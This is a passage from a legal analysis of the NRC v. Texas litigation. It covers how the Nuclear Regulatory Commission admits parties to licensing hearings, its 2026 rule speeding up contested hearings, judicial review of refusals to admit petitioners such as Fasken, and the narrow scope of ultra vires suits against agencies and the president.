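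Utah intervened as a party in the case of Private Fuel Storage, the earlier private store, and litigated for years. In 2003 it persuaded the board that the risk of an Air Force jet crashing into the casks was too high for the project to go ahead as proposed. The applicant won that issue two years later, after a further hearing, and eventually got its license. Utah's experience still shows that a determined host state could win admission and force a real trial of the safety case. Texas had the same option in 2018, but it sent in its comments two years after the deadline to intervene.

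### Fasken and the other petitioners

Four groups petitioned against ISP: the Sierra Club, the anti-nuclear organization Beyond Nuclear, a coalition led by Don't Waste Michigan, and Fasken together with an association of Permian Basin landowners. The board ruled on August 23, 2019, almost a year after the notice, and admitted only the Sierra Club.

Its admitted contention was one of omission. ISP's environmental report relied on studies of two lizard species, the Texas horned lizard and the dunes sagebrush lizard, without making the studies available. After ISP produced them, the board dismissed the contention in November 2019 without deciding whether the storage facility would harm the lizards.

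Beyond Nuclear objected on legal grounds to ISP's application, which left open the possibility that the Department of Energy would own the stored fuel. It argued that the Nuclear Waste Policy Act forbade this while no repository was open. The board rejected the contention because ISP could lawfully contract with the companies that owned the fuel instead. The board also admitted none of the Don't Waste Michigan coalition's many contentions.

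Fasken had also raised concerns about wildlife, but not in a form that the board would admit. After the draft EIS came out in 2020, Fasken asked the board to reopen the record and admit a new contention. This was harder because the board had already closed the proceeding, so Fasken had to meet the test for reopening as well as the ordinary tests and the test for late filings. The reopening test requires a significant safety or environmental issue, raised in time and backed by sworn statements, that would probably have changed the result. The board refused, and the commissioners upheld the refusal in June 2021, three months before the NRC issued the license.

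Admission depends only loosely on how important an objection is. The Sierra Club became a party because of a gap in the paperwork about lizards. Fasken was not admitted, even though its objections to storing fuel in a working oilfield concerned a central feature of the project.

### The pressure for faster hearings

Congress and the White House pushed to change the hearing rules. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set deadlines for certain reactor applications that reuse an approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. The Commission must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting such an application, finish any hearing within two years and decide within 25 months. President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. He gave the Commission at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor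 may keep operating, and told it to streamline public hearings.

The NRC made a modest first change on November 26, 2025, when it issued *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025), effective the same day. The final rule repealed what the Commission called a "discrete number" of rules that it considered contrary to statute or redundant, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025).

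The NRC made its main proposal on March 3, 2026, in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The Commission explained that hearings following its existing milestones would usually run well past the President's deadlines, and that some hearings ran past the milestones too. The main cause was that evidentiary hearings generally did not begin until the staff had finished its review, so the hearing added to the total time. The Commission proposed to start each hearing as soon as practicable after the board admitted a contention.

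Other parts of the proposal would have made admission itself harder. Petitioners would have had to include more of their evidence in the first filing. The board would have ruled on standing and contentions in separate steps, which the law firm Pillsbury described as an attempt to save effort. The Commission also proposed to end discretionary intervention and to require organizations to appear through attorneys and petitioners to name the legal requirement behind each contention. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*, hearing requests would have been due in 30 days and the board's ruling 20 days after the replies.

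The proposal also restricted late contentions. It allowed time for two full rounds of litigation, one on the original contentions and another on any that arose later in the review. After the scheduled end of the first round, a new contention would have to meet the test for reopening the record, even if the proceeding was still going on. A late contention would not count as pending until the board had found good cause for the delay. For some licenses, the Atomic Energy Act requires any hearing to end before the NRC can issue the license, so without this rule an opponent could hold up the license merely by filing a new contention.

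### What survived in the final rule

The Commission announced the final rule on October 30, 2026, in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), and published the text on November 3. It aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Each hearing notice must now give a "Standard Hearing Completion Date," and each case goes onto one of three tracks. The periods below come from *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter.

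| Track | Typical case | Days to request a hearing | Target completion, in days after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an approved design | 60 | 262 |
| Focused | Most license renewals and amendments | 45 | 217 |
| Expedited | Certain small increases in a reactor's power | 30 | 147 to 162 |

A hearing must still begin right after the board admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask the board to dismiss the contention or decide it without a full hearing. The firm deadlines also remain, though several are now 10 to 20 days longer, and a board can extend them only in "extraordinary circumstances." Licensing Board judges still preside, as NRC had promised in March.

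The Commission dropped its proposals to split standing and contentions into separate rounds and to make petitioners present more of their evidence at the start, two of the changes that would have hurt petitioners most. Gayed adds that the rule does not change the standing test or raise the standard for admitting contentions. If so, any remaining duty to name the legal requirement can't add much to the old rule, which already required petitioners to tie each contention to a finding the NRC must make.

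Non-lawyers can still represent themselves, so an individual rancher would not need a lawyer. It is unclear whether a small association may still send one of its officers instead of a lawyer, as the old rules allowed. Gayed's account also does not cover discretionary intervention or the detailed proposals on late contentions. Losing discretionary intervention would have little effect on access to the courts, because a petitioner who cannot show standing before the NRC could rarely show it before a judge.

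One change moves license hearings for uranium enrichment plants from the NRC's formal procedures to its informal ones. In March the Commission had described enrichment plants as the exception to the prevailing view that informal hearings satisfy the Atomic Energy Act. An opponent of an enrichment license could cite that statement against the Commission.

### One case from notice to decision

Suppose the Commission publishes a hearing notice on January 4, 2027 for a new reactor on the Standard track. Gayed reports 60 days for the petition, up to 35 days for the board's ruling on it and 135 days for the decision on the merits. These periods take up 230 of the 262 days, and the remaining 32 match the old allowance of 25 days for answers and seven for replies. The Focused track also leaves 32 days if its ruling is due in 30 days and its decision in 110. If the old allowance still applies, the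 schedule would run as follows.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 4, 2027 | The notice appears in the Federal Register |
| 60 | March 5 | Petitions to intervene are due |
| 85 | March 30 | The applicant and NRC staff answer |
| 92 | April 6 | The petitioner replies |
| 127 | May 11 | The board rules on standing and contentions, and the hearing phase begins |
| 262 | September 23 | The board decides the admitted contentions |
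| 282 | October 13 | Petitions for review by the commissioners are due |

The board's decision takes effect immediately by default, even if someone appeals. If the staff had finished its reviews by then, the Commission could issue the license in the fall of 2027 while the appeal was still pending. A new contention filed mid-case could lengthen the proceeding. That probably explains why Gayed expects most full proceedings to last 11 to 13.5 months, although the longest target in the table of tracks is under nine months.

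In the ISP case, the board ruled on who could take part 359 days after the notice, whereas this schedule would have given it 127 days.

Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said that the final rule "preserves public participation." Gayed, who was recommending shares in a reactor owner, called the result "a clock, not a higher wall." Both descriptions fit the text of the admission tests, but a shorter deadline can also keep people out. An opponent of a license renewal now has 45 days instead of 60 to read the application, find an expert and write a contention that meets all six requirements. Fasken failed even with the full 60 days and a company's resources. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* expects the rule to demand more effort earlier in a case, particularly once the board has granted a hearing.

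The early start could help or hurt challengers who are admitted. They may have to argue a safety issue before the staff has published its own analysis, which can be a useful source of evidence. But the judges will hear the dispute while the staff is still deciding, and the applicant will have spent less time and money on the disputed design.

The Commission estimates that 15 proceedings a year will draw hearing requests. It expects that boards will grant requests in about 60 percent of them and that about a third will reach an evidentiary hearing.

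### Hearings that nobody requests

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing for some licenses, including construction permits for power reactors, even if nobody objects. In these "mandatory" hearings, the commissioners have traditionally questioned the applicant and their own staff at the end of the review to check that it was adequate. ISP's license did not require a mandatory hearing.

The Commission loosened these requirements in 2026 as well. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May 15, removed regulations requiring specific environmental findings. A later policy statement puts more weight on early public participation and simpler procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The statute requires the hearing but leaves its form largely to the Commission. In June,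 the trade publication Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that a bill in Congress, the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, would abolish the hearing requirement for uncontested licenses.

If mandatory hearings were abolished, the public would lose a chance to watch the commissioners question their staff. The change would not affect who can go to court, because attending or speaking at a mandatory hearing does not make anyone a party.

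## Challenging a refusal of party status

A petitioner whom the NRC refuses to admit to a hearing can still go to a court of appeals, but only to challenge the refusal. If the court rules that the NRC should have admitted the petitioner, the petitioner becomes a party and may then contest the license. The U.S. Supreme Court majority described this route in a footnote.

### How a court reviews a refusal

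The Hobbs Act lets only a "party aggrieved" seek judicial review, and someone refused admission to a licensing proceeding is not a party to it. Decades ago, courts made these refusals reviewable by treating the request to intervene as a separate proceeding. The would-be intervenor is a party to that proceeding, and the refusal aggrieves it. Judge Rao (2024) applied this approach for the D.C. Circuit in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a case about Holtec's storage site in New Mexico. The Commission had refused to admit Beyond Nuclear, the Sierra Club, Fasken and several other groups. Rao held that the court could review those refusals but that Beyond Nuclear could not challenge the license itself.

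A petitioner must first appeal to the commissioners on every point it wants to raise in court. It then has 60 days to petition either the D.C. Circuit or the court of appeals for the region where it lives or has its main office.

The court's scrutiny depends on the kind of objection. If the Commission rejected a contention for lack of factual support, the court asks only whether the Commission reasoned sensibly. The Sierra Club and its allies, for instance, cited a 2018 Stanford University report to argue that Holtec had understated the earthquake risk. The Commission answered that the report identified no earthquake near the site more recent than the 2016 government survey Holtec had used. It added that both documents confirmed that no fault near the site had been active in the last 1.6 million years. The court found this reasonable and did not decide for itself how dangerous earthquakes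 might be at the site.

The court owes the Commission no such deference on questions of law and decides for itself whether the petitioner has raised a genuine legal dispute.

### The comparison with lawsuits

The majority defended this arrangement by comparing it with ordinary litigation. In *Marino v. Ortiz* (1988), white police officers tried to appeal the settlement of a discrimination suit over promotions in New York, although they had not been parties to it. The Supreme Court held that only parties may appeal. In *United States ex rel. Eisenstein v. City of New York* (2009), it held that even the federal government is not a party to a fraud suit that a private person brings on its behalf, unless the government intervenes. An outsider who wants to appeal must therefore ask to intervene. If the trial judge refuses, the outsider can appeal the refusal, but can challenge the judgment only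 if that appeal succeeds.

The comparison with trial courts answers part of Gorsuch's complaint that an agency can shield its own decision from review by refusing a challenger party status. A trial judge who refuses intervention also shields their own judgment from an appeal, but this is tolerable because a higher court can correct the refusal.

The Commission both writes and applies its contention rule, whereas trial judges apply Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the Supreme Court adopted under a power that Congress granted and can override. Rule 24 is stricter in one respect, since people who would otherwise have a right to intervene can be kept out if an existing party adequately represents their interest. But it requires them to file only a pleading, not evidence.

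The comparison with a lawsuit is weakest when it comes to the consequences of exclusion. A lawsuit generally does not bind outsiders, who can bring suits of their own. A year after *Marino*, in *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), the Court let white firefighters sue over promotions made under settlements to which they had not been parties. Congress later restricted such suits in employment cases, but the general principle still holds. An outsider to an NRC proceeding, however, usually cannot bring a separate suit, because the Hobbs Act provides the only way to challenge the license. Courts reviewing a refusal therefore have more reason to examine the rules behind it closely, though this doesn't undermine the majority's reading of "party," which rests on the text of the two statutes.

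### What Fasken argued, and what it left out

The D.C. Circuit's *Don't Waste Michigan v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023) is a five-page unsigned decision that resolved eight petitions about the Texas site. The court devoted one paragraph to Fasken, which had appealed the Commission's refusals to admit its late contention and to reopen the record. The court held that Fasken had not shown good cause for filing late. Fasken therefore also failed the stricter test for reopening the record.

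According to the court, Fasken did not appeal the rejection of its original contentions. The Supreme Court majority was therefore slightly imprecise when it described the case as a review of the "denial of its petition to intervene." The difference would not have helped Fasken, because a refusal that nobody appeals within 60 days is as final as one a court has upheld.

Fasken's other, more important omission was not arguing that the Commission's admission rules were stricter than Section 189 allows. It argued only that the Commission had misapplied them, and did not challenge the rules themselves until the later suit over the license. The majority called that challenge a collateral attack, meaning an attempt to use a new suit to reopen a point finally decided in an earlier one. Fasken had already brought the right kind of petition in the right court, and did not seek further review when it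 lost. Gorsuch granted that Fasken "perhaps" could have challenged the rules in that case, but he did not explain why the 2023 judgment should not bind it. He relied instead on his view that commenting had made Fasken a party anyway.

The argument looked hopeless in the D.C. Circuit, which had upheld the contention rule in 1990. Fasken's time to petition the Supreme Court ran out on April 25, 2023. Six days later, the justices agreed to hear *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which they later ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But as a Texas company, Fasken could also have challenged the refusal in the Fifth Circuit, which the 1990 decision did not bind. It challenged only the license there.

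Texas, which never asked to intervene, had no refusal to contest.

### Winning after the license has issued

The D.C. Circuit ruled on Fasken's exclusion sixteen months after the Commission issued the license. The Holtec case took longer. The Commission first refused to admit the petitioners in April 2020, then asked the court to wait because denying the license would make the dispute pointless. The court agreed without comment, took the case up again after the license issued in May 2023, and ruled in August 2024. Waiting spares the court some work, but it also guarantees that no challenger can win admission before the license issues.

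If Fasken had won in January 2023, the court would probably have set aside the refusal and sent the case back for a hearing on Fasken's contention, not on the license as a whole. The license would have stayed in force unless the court or the Commission suspended it, because Fasken's petition challenged the refusal rather than the license. After the hearing, the Commission could have changed or revoked the license. If it had done neither, Fasken could then have gone to court as a party.

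It is unclear how Fasken would then have met the 60-day deadline for challenging the license, which had passed in November 2021. The majority assumed that someone who wins admission can go on to contest the license, but did not explain how they could do so if they won admission after the deadline. Filing before winning admission doesn't help, because the challenger is not yet a party. The D.C. Circuit dismissed Beyond Nuclear's petition against the Texas license for that reason, since the group had filed it while the court was still reviewing its exclusion. Most likely, a reopened proceeding would end in a new order with its own 60-day deadline, but no ruling in these cases settles the point.

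When Beyond Nuclear took the New Mexico case to the Supreme Court, Holtec wrote in a brief that a win for the group would reopen one proceeding and "at most, strike three superfluous words from a license application," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Holtec Urges Supreme Court to Deny Review of Nuclear Waste Case* (2025). Holtec had an interest in minimizing the stakes, but it was roughly right about a contention as narrow as Beyond Nuclear's. But a petitioner who established that the Commission had no power to license private waste storage at all would invalidate the whole license.

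Under 10 CFR 2.206, anyone, party or not, may also ask the Commission to modify, suspend or revoke an existing license. Courts have generally declined to review the Commission's refusals, so such a request is a poor substitute for a hearing.

### Disputing the agency's power

According to the Supreme Court majority, neither Fasken's petition to intervene nor Texas's comments had questioned the Commission's power to license private storage facilities away from reactors. The Fifth Circuit later accepted that objection. Haemer argues that Texas could have raised it with the Commission as a contention.

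Petitioners cannot challenge the Commission's regulations in a hearing without a waiver (10 CFR 2.335). The 1980 regulations expressly provide for spent fuel storage facilities away from reactors, so a contention that the law forbids such facilities is an attack on the regulations. A waiver is unlikely, because a lack of statutory power would affect every such facility equally. A board would therefore probably reject the contention. Filing it can still be sensible, because the petitioner could appeal the rejection to the commissioners and then take the legal question to a court, which would decide it without deferring to the Commission.

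Objectors cannot avoid filing a contention by asking the Commission to dismiss the proceeding. Beyond Nuclear's *Motion to Dismiss Licensing Proceedings* (2018) asked the Commission to dismiss both the Texas and the New Mexico applications as violations of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. The Commission denied the motion but let Beyond Nuclear make the same arguments in a petition to intervene. Beyond Nuclear challenged the denial in court, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2019 because the denial was not a final order. The Commission also denied Fasken's motion to dismiss.

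In the New Mexico case, the Sierra Club and its allies argued that the Commission had no power to license any storage facility away from a reactor. The board could have treated this as a forbidden attack on the regulations, but instead rejected the argument by relying on *Bullcreek v. NRC*, a 2004 decision in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the Commission's power. The groups then failed to raise the argument before the commissioners, as their lawyer conceded at oral argument, so Rao declined to consider it. They would probably have lost on it anyway, because *Bullcreek* binds later panels of the same court.

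Beyond Nuclear preserved a narrower objection, similar to the one it had made against ISP. Holtec had first applied to store only fuel owned by the Department of Energy, which everyone agreed would be unlawful for now. It then amended the application to cover privately owned fuel now and government-owned fuel if Congress allowed it. Beyond Nuclear argued that the Commission could not even consider such an application. The Commission found no genuine dispute, since nobody claimed the government could own the fuel under current law. Rao agreed and held that a license may include a term that takes effect only if the law changes.

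In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Beyond Nuclear's lawyers, Curran and Goldstein (2025), accused the Commission of manipulating the process so that their client would never get a "day in court" on that term. The Commission had refused a hearing because everyone agreed on the law, and it had drafted the license so that Holtec would not need a new one if the law changed. The lawyers were right that Beyond Nuclear would probably never get a hearing, but three judges did consider whether the term was lawful and ruled against Beyond Nuclear.

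Reviewing the refusal can therefore come close to reviewing the license when the objection is purely legal, like this one. The earthquake contention did not get comparable review, because the court asked only whether the Commission had reasonably found the evidence insufficient. The majority glossed over this difference when it wrote that would-be intervenors are "guaranteed judicial review" of either the refusal or the license.

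On January 12, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Beyond Nuclear's case. That denial sets no precedent on any of these questions. ANS's *Supreme Court nixes Beyond Nuclear’s CISF challenge* (2026) reports that Holtec was already pausing the project by then because of opposition from New Mexico.

### Do the contention rules fit Section 189?

Gorsuch thought Section 189 required the Commission to admit the company as a party once the board had accepted that the license might affect Fasken's interests. He read "any such person" to mean anyone with an affected interest, whether or not they also have a well-supported objection.

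In a January 2013 memorandum, the NRC based the contention requirement on the word "request." It said that the Act requires a hearing only when an affected person makes an "acceptable" request, but Congress did not write "acceptable." The word "hearing" gives the NRC a better argument, because a hearing has to be about something, so the NRC can reasonably ask people what they dispute. That word gives less support for demanding facts or expert opinion within weeks of the notice, before the staff has published its own analysis.

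The majority pointed out that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the rules 35 years earlier. In that case the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the stricter rule of 1989 "on its face," before the Commission had applied it to anyone. The group objected to how the rule worked together with an older one on late filings, and did not claim that the 1989 rule was illegal by itself.

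Contentions were due well before the staff released its safety and environmental studies. A petitioner who found a problem in those studies had to file late, and a late contention had to pass a five-factor balancing test. The Commission could refuse it even if the information had not existed earlier. Under the looser standard that applied before 1989, opponents could avoid filing late by submitting broad contentions that anticipated what the staff might find. The Commission admitted that the new rule would eliminate many of these broad contentions. The group argued that the two rules together denied people the hearing required by Section 189.

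Judge Silberman rejected the argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1990), because the Act requires a "hearing" without describing one and courts may not impose procedures that Congress did not prescribe. He held that the Commission may turn away a latecomer who has only new evidence on an issue that was apparent from the start. He also recognized that, under a 1984 decision, the Commission may not bar everyone from raising an issue that it agrees is material to the license. A court could review the rules later if they ever barred everyone from raising such an issue when nobody could have raised it sooner.

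Gorsuch read the decision narrowly, and he was right that it did not test the contention rule alone. Five days after the ruling, the NRC's own solicitor, Cordes (1990), told the commissioners in *Litigation Report 1990-33* that the group "did not challenge the heightened pleading requirement alone." The Commission has since replaced the five-factor test with the present good-cause rule, so the combination that the court upheld no longer exists. But Silberman repeated an earlier holding that Section 189 "does not confer the automatic right of intervention upon anyone," which is hard to reconcile with Gorsuch's view that an affected interest is enough.

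Gorsuch's other objection was that the 1990 court had relied on *Chevron* deference. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But Silberman cited *Chevron* only once, after a series of older cases about agencies' control over their own procedures, and most of his argument does not depend on it. The Court also said in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions do not lose their force merely because they relied on *Chevron*, and that Congress can still leave some choices to an agency.

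A D.C. Circuit panel would therefore probably still follow the 1990 decision, but another court of appeals could interpret Section 189 for itself. In that court, a challenger would have a decent argument against having to provide evidence early, but a weak one against having to state a contention at all.

### Has anyone attacked the rules?

Gorsuch wrote that "perhaps someone should consider doing just that," and Haemer also thought the issue might return. Beyond Nuclear was well placed to try when it petitioned the Supreme Court four months after the Texas ruling, but its question to the justices concerned the term about government-owned fuel, not the contention rules. No challenge based on Section 189 appears to have reached a court by early December 2026.

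The next petitioner whom the Commission rejects for lack of an admissible contention could challenge the intervention rules themselves. The majority said that Fasken had the opportunity to do so when it appealed its exclusion, so other rejected petitioners should have it too.

The 2026 hearing rule gives challengers a second opportunity. The Commission published it on November 3, so people who commented on the proposal have until early January 2027 to petition under the Hobbs Act. But the Commission left the tests for contentions almost unchanged, so it could argue that any challenge to them is decades late. It made a similar argument in 1990, saying that the Union of Concerned Scientists was really attacking the old late-filing rule. Silberman heard the case anyway, because the group claimed that the new rule had made the old one harsher. A challenger could now argue that the old contention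 tests are harder to meet in 30 or 45 days than they were in 60.

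## Suits claiming that an agency acted wholly outside its powers

Texas and Fasken had one argument that did not depend on being parties to the licensing proceeding. They claimed that the Commission had no power to license private storage of spent fuel away from a reactor, so a court could intervene regardless of what the Hobbs Act required. Lawyers call this ultra vires review, from the Latin for "beyond the powers." The Fifth Circuit relied on it to rule on the license, but no Supreme Court justice defended it.

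### Beyond its powers, or just wrong

In an ordinary petition under the Hobbs Act, a challenger can win by showing that the agency misread its statute, even if the mistake is subtle and good judges might disagree about it. An ultra vires claim is much harder to win because the challenger must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition. Such a claim rests on the courts' old power to issue injunctions rather than on any review statute.

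Every legal error takes an agency beyond its powers in some sense, since Congress never authorizes an agency to break the law. Judge Frank Easterbrook made this point in a 1986 railroad case, which a dissenting judge quoted when the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the Texas case. Easterbrook wrote that "exceeding the power" of an agency "may be a synonym for 'wrong.'" If the phrase means only that, a statute limiting who may sue would bar only challengers who would have lost anyway.

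### From a mail-order healer to a union election

Ultra vires review began when most people harmed by a federal agency had no statute to sue under. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), the Postmaster General had stopped mail delivery to a Missouri school that offered to heal people through the power of the mind, because he considered the business a fraud. The Supreme Court held that the postal fraud laws did not cover a difference of opinion about whether such healing worked, and that courts could grant relief against official action "unauthorized by any law."

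The APA gave most such people a statutory right to sue in 1946. The leading case on the ultra vires review that remained is the Supreme Court's *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). William Kyne was president of a union of engineers and scientists at a Westinghouse plant in Cheektowaga, New York, according to the trial court's findings in *Kyne v. Leedom* (1956). The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, had to decide which employees would bargain together. It put 233 professionals in one unit with nine nonprofessionals because the two groups had similar interests at work and the unit would still be overwhelmingly professional.

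That reason was sensible, but under the National Labor Relations Act the Board "shall not" approve a mixed unit unless a majority of the professionals vote for it, and the Board had refused to hold a vote. According to a summary in vLex's *Kyne v. Leedom*, the Board did not contest on appeal that it had broken this rule. It argued instead that the engineers could not sue, because its decision about the unit was only a step toward bargaining and so neither the APA nor the labor statute allowed review. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, over two dissents, because the Board had used a power that Congress had specifically withheld.

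Later challengers tried to extend *Kyne* and mostly failed. In *Boire v. Greyhound Corp.* (1964), Greyhound challenged the Board's finding that it and a cleaning contractor jointly employed the workers who cleaned its Florida bus terminals. The Court held that a possibly mistaken judgment about the facts was not enough to allow a suit under *Kyne*. In *Railway Clerks v. Association for the Benefit of Non-Contract Employees* (1965), opponents of a union objected to an election ballot with no box for "no union." They also lost, because they could not identify a statute that required one.

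*Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991) added another limit. A bank holding company asked a court to halt proceedings that the Federal Reserve had brought against it. The Supreme Court refused, partly because the company, unlike the engineers in *Kyne*, could later challenge any final order in a court of appeals.

### The Fifth Circuit's wider exception

The exception that let Texas and Fasken sue came from a footnote in *American Trucking Associations v. ICC* (1982). The Fifth Circuit remarked there that someone who had not been a party before the agency could still sue in "two rare instances," when claiming that the agency had exceeded its power or that the statute empowering the agency was unconstitutional. The court applied the first of these in a 1984 trucking case, so the panel that heard the Texas case in 2023 considered itself bound.

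The Fifth Circuit (2023) allowed only one of Texas's three arguments, the one about the Commission's power to license the storage facility. It also allowed only one of Fasken's four, an objection to a license condition that Fasken said the Nuclear Waste Policy Act prohibited. It excluded, for example, Texas's complaint that the Commission had not assessed the risk of a terrorist attack and Fasken's complaint about how ISP had chosen the site.

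Judge Stephen Higginson, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, found this sorting arbitrary. The panel had turned away Texas's claim under the APA but accepted Fasken's, which also alleged an APA violation. Higginson reasoned that an agency that acts arbitrarily breaks the law, and he asked why it had not also exceeded its power. Easterbrook had identified the same weakness in the exception, which worked only if judges could tell what a claim was "really" about.

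Higginson also attacked the exception's origins. The 1982 footnote relied on Interstate Commerce Commission cases from 1968 and earlier, but Congress did not bring that agency's orders under the Hobbs Act until 1975. Judge Edith Jones, defending the panel, replied that the Fifth Circuit's own trucking decisions came after 1975 and cited the Hobbs Act. She was right about that, but it doesn't explain why cases from before the change should override the party requirement that came with it. Four other circuits had rejected the exception and none had adopted it. One of the four was the Tenth Circuit, in a 2023 case that New Mexico brought against the same Texas license.

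Jones's argument from *Kyne* was stronger, because that case shows that courts can hear some claims without a review statute. But the Fifth Circuit's exception was far broader than *Kyne*, since it did not require a challenger to identify a specific prohibition or show that there was no other way to get into court.

### Why the Supreme Court refused

The U.S. Supreme Court gave two independent grounds for rejecting the claims. The first was that Texas and Fasken had tried to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument" as a claim that the Commission had acted wholly outside its powers. They accepted for this purpose that the Commission had a general power to license storage, but argued that this power did not cover private storage away from reactors. The D.C. Circuit had rejected that argument in 2004. The majority said that even if the D.C. Circuit was wrong, the Commission's error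 would be an ordinary one.

The other ground was that the challengers could obtain judicial review another way, by petitioning to intervene. Jones had argued that the Commission's refusal to let Fasken intervene left it with no other way to get review, but Fasken had already challenged that refusal in the D.C. Circuit and lost.

This ground has the wider effect, because it would defeat even a claim as strong as the one in *Kyne*. The same path to review exists in every NRC licensing proceeding, so it is hard to imagine an ultra vires suit against an NRC license surviving it. A challenger's best hope would be to argue that the path was inadequate. *MCorp* requires a "meaningful and adequate" opportunity for review, and someone who could not have known of the problem before the deadline might argue that a late petition to intervene did not provide one.

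The majority also found it unusual that the challengers had brought their claims directly to a court of appeals, which normally reviews what a lower court or agency has done. Ultra vires suits begin in a district court, as Kyne's did, and Fasken's lawyer conceded at oral argument that no precedent supported starting one in a court of appeals. The claims would also have failed in a district court, because both of the main grounds for rejecting them would still apply there.

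The second anomaly was that Fasken said the Hobbs Act's 60-day limit applied to its ultra vires claim but the "party aggrieved" requirement did not, even though Congress put both in the same sentence. Fasken never explained the difference, and Texas did not dispute that the deadline applied. Arguing that neither applied would have been consistent but unattractive, because an outsider could then have challenged a license years after the company had built the storage facility.

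Justice Gorsuch did not adopt the ultra vires theory in his dissent, as the majority pointed out. Haemer sees an apparent consensus of nine justices that the *Kyne* exception is very narrow and did not apply. That reads a little too much into Gorsuch's silence. He thought Texas and Fasken were parties, so he did not need an exception for nonparties. Still, he considered the license plainly illegal, and if he had thought that was enough for an ultra vires claim, he had good reason to say so.

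The other half of the 1982 footnote concerns challenges to the constitutionality of the agency's own statute. The Supreme Court did not discuss that half, and neither did the Fifth Circuit when it dismissed the petition on remand.

### The test on two invented statutes

Suppose Congress lets a Ferry Board license "passenger ferries" and does not mention hovercraft. The Board licenses a hovercraft service across a bay, and a rowing club objects that a hovercraft is not a ferry. The club might well win in an ordinary review, because a judge would decide for herself what "ferry" means. The same argument fails as an ultra vires claim, because no provision forbids licensing hovercraft and the dispute is about how far a general power extends.

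Suppose Congress adds a sentence saying the Board "shall not license a hovercraft in any harbor unless a majority of the harbor's registered boat owners have voted for it." The Board issues a license without holding a vote, and the boat owners sue. Their case shares nearly every feature of Kyne's. The prohibition is specific, the Board plainly ignored it, and Congress wrote it to protect the boat owners.

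The boat owners could still lose. If the ferry statute contained a hearing procedure like the one in Section 189, a court would tell them to use it. If it contained no special procedure, they could probably sue under the APA and would not need ultra vires review, which matters only when both routes are closed. If the Board had held a vote but counted some owners who had since sold their boats, the case would look more like *Boire* than *Kyne*.

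The Nuclear Waste Policy Act falls somewhere between the two ferry statutes. Congress provided that nothing in the Act "shall be construed to" authorize private storage away from reactors, and Gorsuch read this as part of a ban. But the provision is in form an instruction about how to read the statute, which is less direct than an order that the Commission "shall not" do something.

### Suits against the president

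Ultra vires review matters most today in suits over the president's actions, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* predicted that the 2025 decision would do little harm to such suits. It was written soon after the ruling by a lawyer whose organization advises people bringing them. It argued that the strict test was decades old and applied to claims that an agency had exceeded its statute, while courts had been more generous with constitutional claims and challenges to the president's own acts.

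Two months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025) applied the strict test to a presidential policy anyway. On the first day of his second term, President Trump had ordered a halt to foreign aid that did not fit his foreign policy. Organizations that depended on the aid sued, and a district judge ordered the government to make available the full amount Congress had appropriated. The appeals court threw out that order 2 to 1.

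The grantees had argued, among other things, that the government was acting ultra vires. The court required them to show that no statute expressly barred review, that no other procedure for review was available, and that the government had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. It added that the prohibition must protect the rights of the person suing. The grantees failed the third requirement. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the executive branch withhold appropriated money if it follows certain procedures, and the court found no specific prohibition that the government had violated in an extreme way. It quoted the line from the Texas case about dressing up a typical statutory argument as an ultra vires claim.

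The grantees' main claim was that withholding the money violated the separation of powers. The court rejected that as well, because under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) a plaintiff cannot turn a violation of a statute into a constitutional claim just by invoking the separation of powers. Judge Florence Pan dissented. She thought that a president who refuses to spend appropriated money over a policy disagreement plainly presents a constitutional question, and that the government had not properly raised the argument on which it won. On August 28, the full court declined to rehear the case, *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025).

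Lawfare's forecast therefore proved too optimistic, at least in Washington, where many suits against the government begin. The panel said that ultra vires review "remains available" against a president who violates a clear prohibition. But a plaintiff who cannot point to such a violation, and whom *Dalton* bars from pleading a constitutional claim, may have no claim left. A contributor to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, complained that the D.C. Circuit's broad use of *Dalton* had let seemingly unlawful policies continue even where the administration barely defended their legality.

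The Tenth Circuit has been more open to these suits. Utah and other plaintiffs claimed that President Biden exceeded his authority under the Antiquities Act when he expanded two national monuments in the state. A district judge dismissed the case, citing sovereign immunity, the rule that the government cannot be sued without its consent. On June 23, 2026, the appeals court revived part of it in a 2-1 decision, according to ELR's *Garfield County, Utah v. Trump* (2026). The court reasoned that a president who exceeds the limits Congress set is not acting for the government and so has no immunity.

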